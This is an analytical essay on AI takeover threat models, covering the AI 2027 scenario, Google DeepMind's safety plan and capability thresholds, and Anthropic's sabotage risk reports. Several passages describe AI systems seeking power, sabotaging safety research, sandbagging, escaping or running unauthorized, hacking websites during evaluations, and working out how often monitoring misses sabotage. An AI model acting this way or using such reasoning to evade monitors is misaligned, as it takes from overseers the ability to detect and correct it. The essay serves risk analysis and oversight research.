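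The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average the grades. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% of the story's pace, while grouping similar predictions gives 58% to 66%. Still, the authors could estimate how fast events moved relative to their story, which exposed it to evidence in a way that Christiano did not expose his.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to sceptics of the November forecast, but also reports that Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

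### The account of misalignment

Agent-4's goals did not come from a simulation. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes six kinds of goal that Agent-3 might have, gives arguments for and against each, and ends with guesses about which would feature prominently in its behaviour.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
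| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or broadly useful goals such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a system could have several goals at once. Kokotajlo thought reward was ten times as likely to matter as his co-author Thomas Larsen did. Lifland told AXRP he thought the authors had given the story's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

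The story describes how such goals could develop. OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest, and then trains it to succeed at long, difficult tasks. Gathering resources and impressing people help with many tasks, so Agent-3 initially does these things to be a better assistant. Reasoning from that purpose every time takes computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and Agent-3 comes to pursue resources and impress people for their own sake. Agent-4's training continues the process. Its evaluators can check honesty only in narrow areas, so elsewhere they also reward claims that merely look honest. The story therefore combines both technical causes in DeepMind's classification, and they lead to misaligned power-seeking.

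This is a fuller development model than Part II had, and each step is plausible. But the authors could replace it without changing any figure in the timelines or takeoff models. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is aligned and still becomes superintelligent. If every capability milestone arrived on schedule, we would learn that the authors were good at forecasting capabilities, but we would learn very little about whether a system like Agent-4 would seek power.

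The numbers are more relevant to the second half of Clarke's fifth claim, that people lose the ability to put things right. Christiano didn't specify how quickly AI would change compared with how quickly people could respond. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week while a committee argues about inconclusive evidence. If the same takeoff took five times as long, researchers would have much more time to investigate the warning signs. The AI 2027 team also tried to write an ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months and people still succeeded, but Lifland said they had trouble making it realistic because it needed such favourable geopolitics. That is some evidence that a short lead is dangerous, though it depends on what the same people who wrote the race could imagine.

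AI 2027 connects its account of misalignment to something people can observe. In the story, from March 2027, Agent-3 reasons in strings of numbers that humans can't read. If the first systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in English, and their writing mostly reflects their thinking, misalignment would be much easier to notice. AI 2027 says its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

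## Threat models in laboratory safety documents since 2025

In April 2025, the month AI 2027 appeared, Google DeepMind published a plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI. The lead author was Rohin Shah, who had complained in 2021 that no compelling threat models existed. The plan had to settle which threats the company's safety researchers would work on and which they would set aside.

Shah and colleagues cover only incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. With most risks, they argue, a company can release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. That approach fails if the first problem could be a catastrophe. They compare the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

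### Four areas of risk

The plan divides the risks into four areas.

| Area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
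| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

The areas differ mainly in who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. Mistakes and structural risks have no adversary and differ in how long the harm takes to develop. A mistake results from a short series of outputs, while a structural risk builds up so slowly that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it.

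Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what an AI system "knows", a word they use very broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. In one example, developers reward a trading system for making money and penalize it only when they catch it trading on inside information. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, but this is still misalignment. The definition therefore covers systems that mislead people without any thought of doing so, a case that a commenter had raised against the DeepMind team's 2022 threat model. By contrast, if a system jokes about death when nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, it has only made a mistake.

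Shah and colleagues grouped risks by what would prevent them. A company can stop a hacker by restricting access to its model, but it needs other methods if the model itself is the adversary. Shah and colleagues accept that their groups overlap and leave gaps, whereas Critch and Russell sorted harms by responsibility and wanted every harm to fit exactly one category.

The plan also relies on five assumptions about how AI will develop. Companies will keep using roughly today's methods. AI abilities will not stop at the human level. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030. AI may speed up its own development. Abilities will not jump suddenly unless computing power and research effort do too. The last two assumptions are compatible. If AI made research ten times as fast, a year of warning signs would arrive in about five weeks, but researchers could still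 expect to see them in order.

Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They set aside mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged releases, should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They set aside structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which is hard for an AI developer to provide.

### Where Christiano's story fits

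Part II of Christiano's story belongs under misalignment. The plan's main concern there is deceptive alignment, and its example is an AI system that writes code, a version of Christiano's influence-seeker in a single workplace. Its developers reward it according to how many of its changes they put into use, and it learns to pursue that number instead of good code. Once they trust it, they give it more permissions and check its work less. It then finds other ways to get its changes into use, which puts it in conflict with the people overseeing it.

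Shah and colleagues split this story into three factors and judge each separately. They think AI systems are very likely to become able to plan towards a variety of goals. They also think developers will probably reward some misaligned behaviour, because specification gaming is common and hard to avoid. They are least sure that a system would generalize from these rewards to a harmful long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. When they wrote the plan, they had seen goal misgeneralization, but no case in which it produced long-term goals. The power-seeking theorems don't settle whether a system would generalize in this way either.

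Part I is harder to classify. It resembles another of the plan's examples, in which an AI system designs a city, fabricates polls showing support for it and hides complaints. This is misalignment because the system knows that most people would dislike the design. Christiano's police systems would be misaligned for the same reason if, against their developers' wishes, they suppressed complaints.

The popular version of Part I, which involves no power-seeking, looks like a structural risk, because repairing one police force's software would do little about the millions of other systems pursuing simple goals. Shah and colleagues list gradual loss of control as a structural risk, citing both Critch and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

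The plan's description of structural risks assumes that people have plenty of time to respond, which Christiano doubted. But the plan also allows for AI research to accelerate until people have very little time to notice problems and react.

The plan leaves threats it classes as structural for future work, but predicts that its alignment research will help with them indirectly. For example, a government that wants AI systems to respect a loosely worded rule needs developers who know how to train systems to follow it.

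The first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published in 2025, grouped threats by their outcome. It distinguished three forms of loss of control: somebody might deliberately create a system that undermines human control, a system might do so against its developers' wishes, or people might passively lose control as they come to rely on AI. The report therefore treated AI takeover and a slow loss of control as forms of the same danger. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues assign the three forms to misuse, misalignment and structural risks respectively, and only the last is out of scope. The international report and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also differ over which outcomes count as loss of control and how soon to expect them.

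### From a scenario to a capability level

The plan is a research agenda, and companies use other documents to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such policies from twelve developers, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives capability thresholds from harm scenarios. The company first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need for each scenario to happen, and calls this threshold a critical capability level. Since April 2026 it has also defined tracked capability levels for significant but less than severe harm.

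Four of the levels bear directly on the stories.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its setting and get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |
| Research acceleration (critical) | Help make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Research automation (critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
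| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |

Google DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching a level. For critical levels, it also sets an earlier alert threshold to give it time to prepare safeguards. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's governance body has to approve the safety case before the model is released. For the research levels, the company can also use its own rate of progress as evidence. Evidence like METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up could show that a company had reached the acceleration level.

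Whether a model reaches the stealth level depends on its abilities, not its goals. This lets Google DeepMind postpone the question that most divided Soares and Garfinkel, whether training would produce a system that seeks power. Once a model reaches the level, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from its own internal use of the model. The question about goals returns at this stage, because the company may accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations.

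Such judgements are hard for outsiders to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic publishes a broader argument about the risk from its models, including those it only uses internally. A pilot version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4. The report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to the summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

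The first full version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), defines sabotage as an AI system using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report describes eight pathways. Two involve interference with safety research, and two involve a model corrupting code or training data to influence future models. In another two, a model escapes Anthropic's computers or keeps running inside them without authorization. The last two involve sabotage within other AI developers and within governments.

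Sabotage causes harm indirectly, so Anthropic compares its harm to that of the catastrophe it could help bring about. If sabotage raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 4% to 6%, its expected harm is half that of the original risk. Anthropic considers this sort of effect very unlikely if people closely review everything a model does. It considers the effect highly plausible if models work like senior technical staff with very little oversight, although the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and how well people monitor them.

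Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave this argument a more mathematical form. Part of the total risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of the eight pathways. The report divides this part by whether there is reason to think the misalignment exists and whether it is pervasive (appearing in a wide range of situations) or context-dependent (appearing only in particular ones). For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The table follows the summary of Anthropic's ratings in the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

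| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low in combination with harm | Low in combination with probability | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If testing and monitoring would reveal such a goal 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. But if the model can hide its goal well enough that testing and monitoring would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

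The factors in the second row also depend on each other, which was Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's six premises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, the company's oversight has already failed. The same oversight is then less likely to prevent the harm.

In February, Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible. In April, after developing a more capable model, Mythos Preview, it still called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low". Mowshowitz explains that the company's claims implied a very low risk from the eight pathways, but it chose the higher rating to allow for its own uncertainty. By then Anthropic was also assessing Model 2, an unreleased system that its staff used heavily for coding and other work, as Axios reported in *Anthropic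 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### One pathway from story to test

One of Anthropic's eight pathways, the targeted undermining of safety research, is what Agent-4 does in AI 2027. To make this story testable, we can split it into four conditions:

1. The company uses the model for safety research without checking all its work.
2. The model understands its situation and is able to spoil the research without anyone noticing.
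3. It has a goal that gives it a reason to do so.
4. The company fails to catch it in time.

The company can check the first condition by looking at how its staff use the model. Tests of a model's ability to sabotage work provide evidence about the second, and Google DeepMind's stealth level could serve as a threshold for it. The third is the hardest to test. Anthropic examines its models for signs of harmful goals before release, but a model might detect that it is being examined and behave differently.

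*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out Anthropic's August argument about the fourth condition as a chain of four claims. A model that was trying to cause harm would probably make many attempts. Many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors its models. Monitoring would detect at least one, and the company would then prevent the harm.

For example, suppose a model attempts sabotage 20 times, the company monitors 80% of the attempts, and monitoring detects a quarter of those. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of detection, and the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is about 1%. If the model makes only two attempts, the chance that both go unnoticed is 64%. The calculation also assumes that each attempt's chance of detection is independent of the others. If monitoring always misses one type of sabotage, a model that uses only that type could repeat it indefinitely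 without being caught.

Researchers can test this argument without knowing whether the model has a hidden goal. Shah and colleagues describe control evaluations, in which researchers make a model attempt a harmless substitute for the real damage and measure how often it succeeds. If it often succeeded, the claim that the company would catch real sabotage would be in doubt.

The test is less useful for a model that does its research slightly worse than it could. Agent-4 appears to do this too, and Anthropic treats it as a separate pathway called diffuse sandbagging. There may be no single suspicious act to detect, only weaker results. Anthropic argues that this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and people have some chance of catching it.

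Real events have also cast doubt on the claim about detection. Mowshowitz notes that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the models hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The company's monitoring may have been better elsewhere, but people are supposed to be watching during an evaluation.

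Outside reviewers have broadly supported Anthropic's conclusions but doubted some of the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the February assessment and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR's confidence also came partly from the fact that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is better evidence against a model that misbehaves often than against one that is waiting for a good opportunity.

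METR's review of the August argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes risk reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

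### Slow risks and single models

Anthropic also claims that its list of eight pathways is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees because the company planned its defences around them, so good defences against these pathways are weak evidence of protection against a danger that nobody listed. He compares this to judging a system on the examples it trained on, when a fair test would use examples it had not seen.

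Some of the dangers missing from these documents involve more than one model. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment could spread while AI systems are in use, and that nearly all company reports have failed to discuss this. Testing each model before release could miss such spread.

Society-wide risks are harder still to fit into these documents. Suppose every firm in Critch's production web runs on Google's models. If no model has reached a capability level, Google DeepMind treats each one as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. A model that could run a construction company by itself would probably have reached one of the research levels. But Google DeepMind would then respond with better security and more checks on the model's behaviour, neither of which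 would reveal how much people depended on automated firms.

The manipulation level is closest to Part I of Christiano's story, in which corporations use AI to manipulate their customers and investors. Google DeepMind places this level under misuse and recommends less security for it than for the research levels. One reason is that the harm would develop more slowly, giving society a chance to defend itself, though society loses that chance in Christiano's story.

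The companies give practical reasons for their choice. Shah and colleagues write that governance is at least as important as technical work, but that methods designed for a single model can't solve structural problems. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* explains that the company's scaling policy, which requires the risk reports, is specifically about catastrophic risks, and that the company uses a broader framework for other harms. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage because the potential damage is so large and because working on it now provides experience with problems that will become more serious later.

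Anthropic does include one society-wide danger. Its threat model for automated research covers the possibility that rapid progress upsets the balance of power within or between countries, even if people keep control of the AI. Anthropic still watches for this danger mainly by measuring how much research its models can do, which is a reasonable early warning but doesn't measure who is gaining power.

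This division of labour is sensible if somebody else deals with the structural risks. However, competition between AI companies is one of those risks, and it affects how they apply their thresholds. When deciding whether to release a model that could be misused, Google DeepMind considers whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. If they do, its release probably adds little risk. But if every company reasoned this way, the total risk would still grow. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by also estimating what the risk would be if all developers had similar models and practices.
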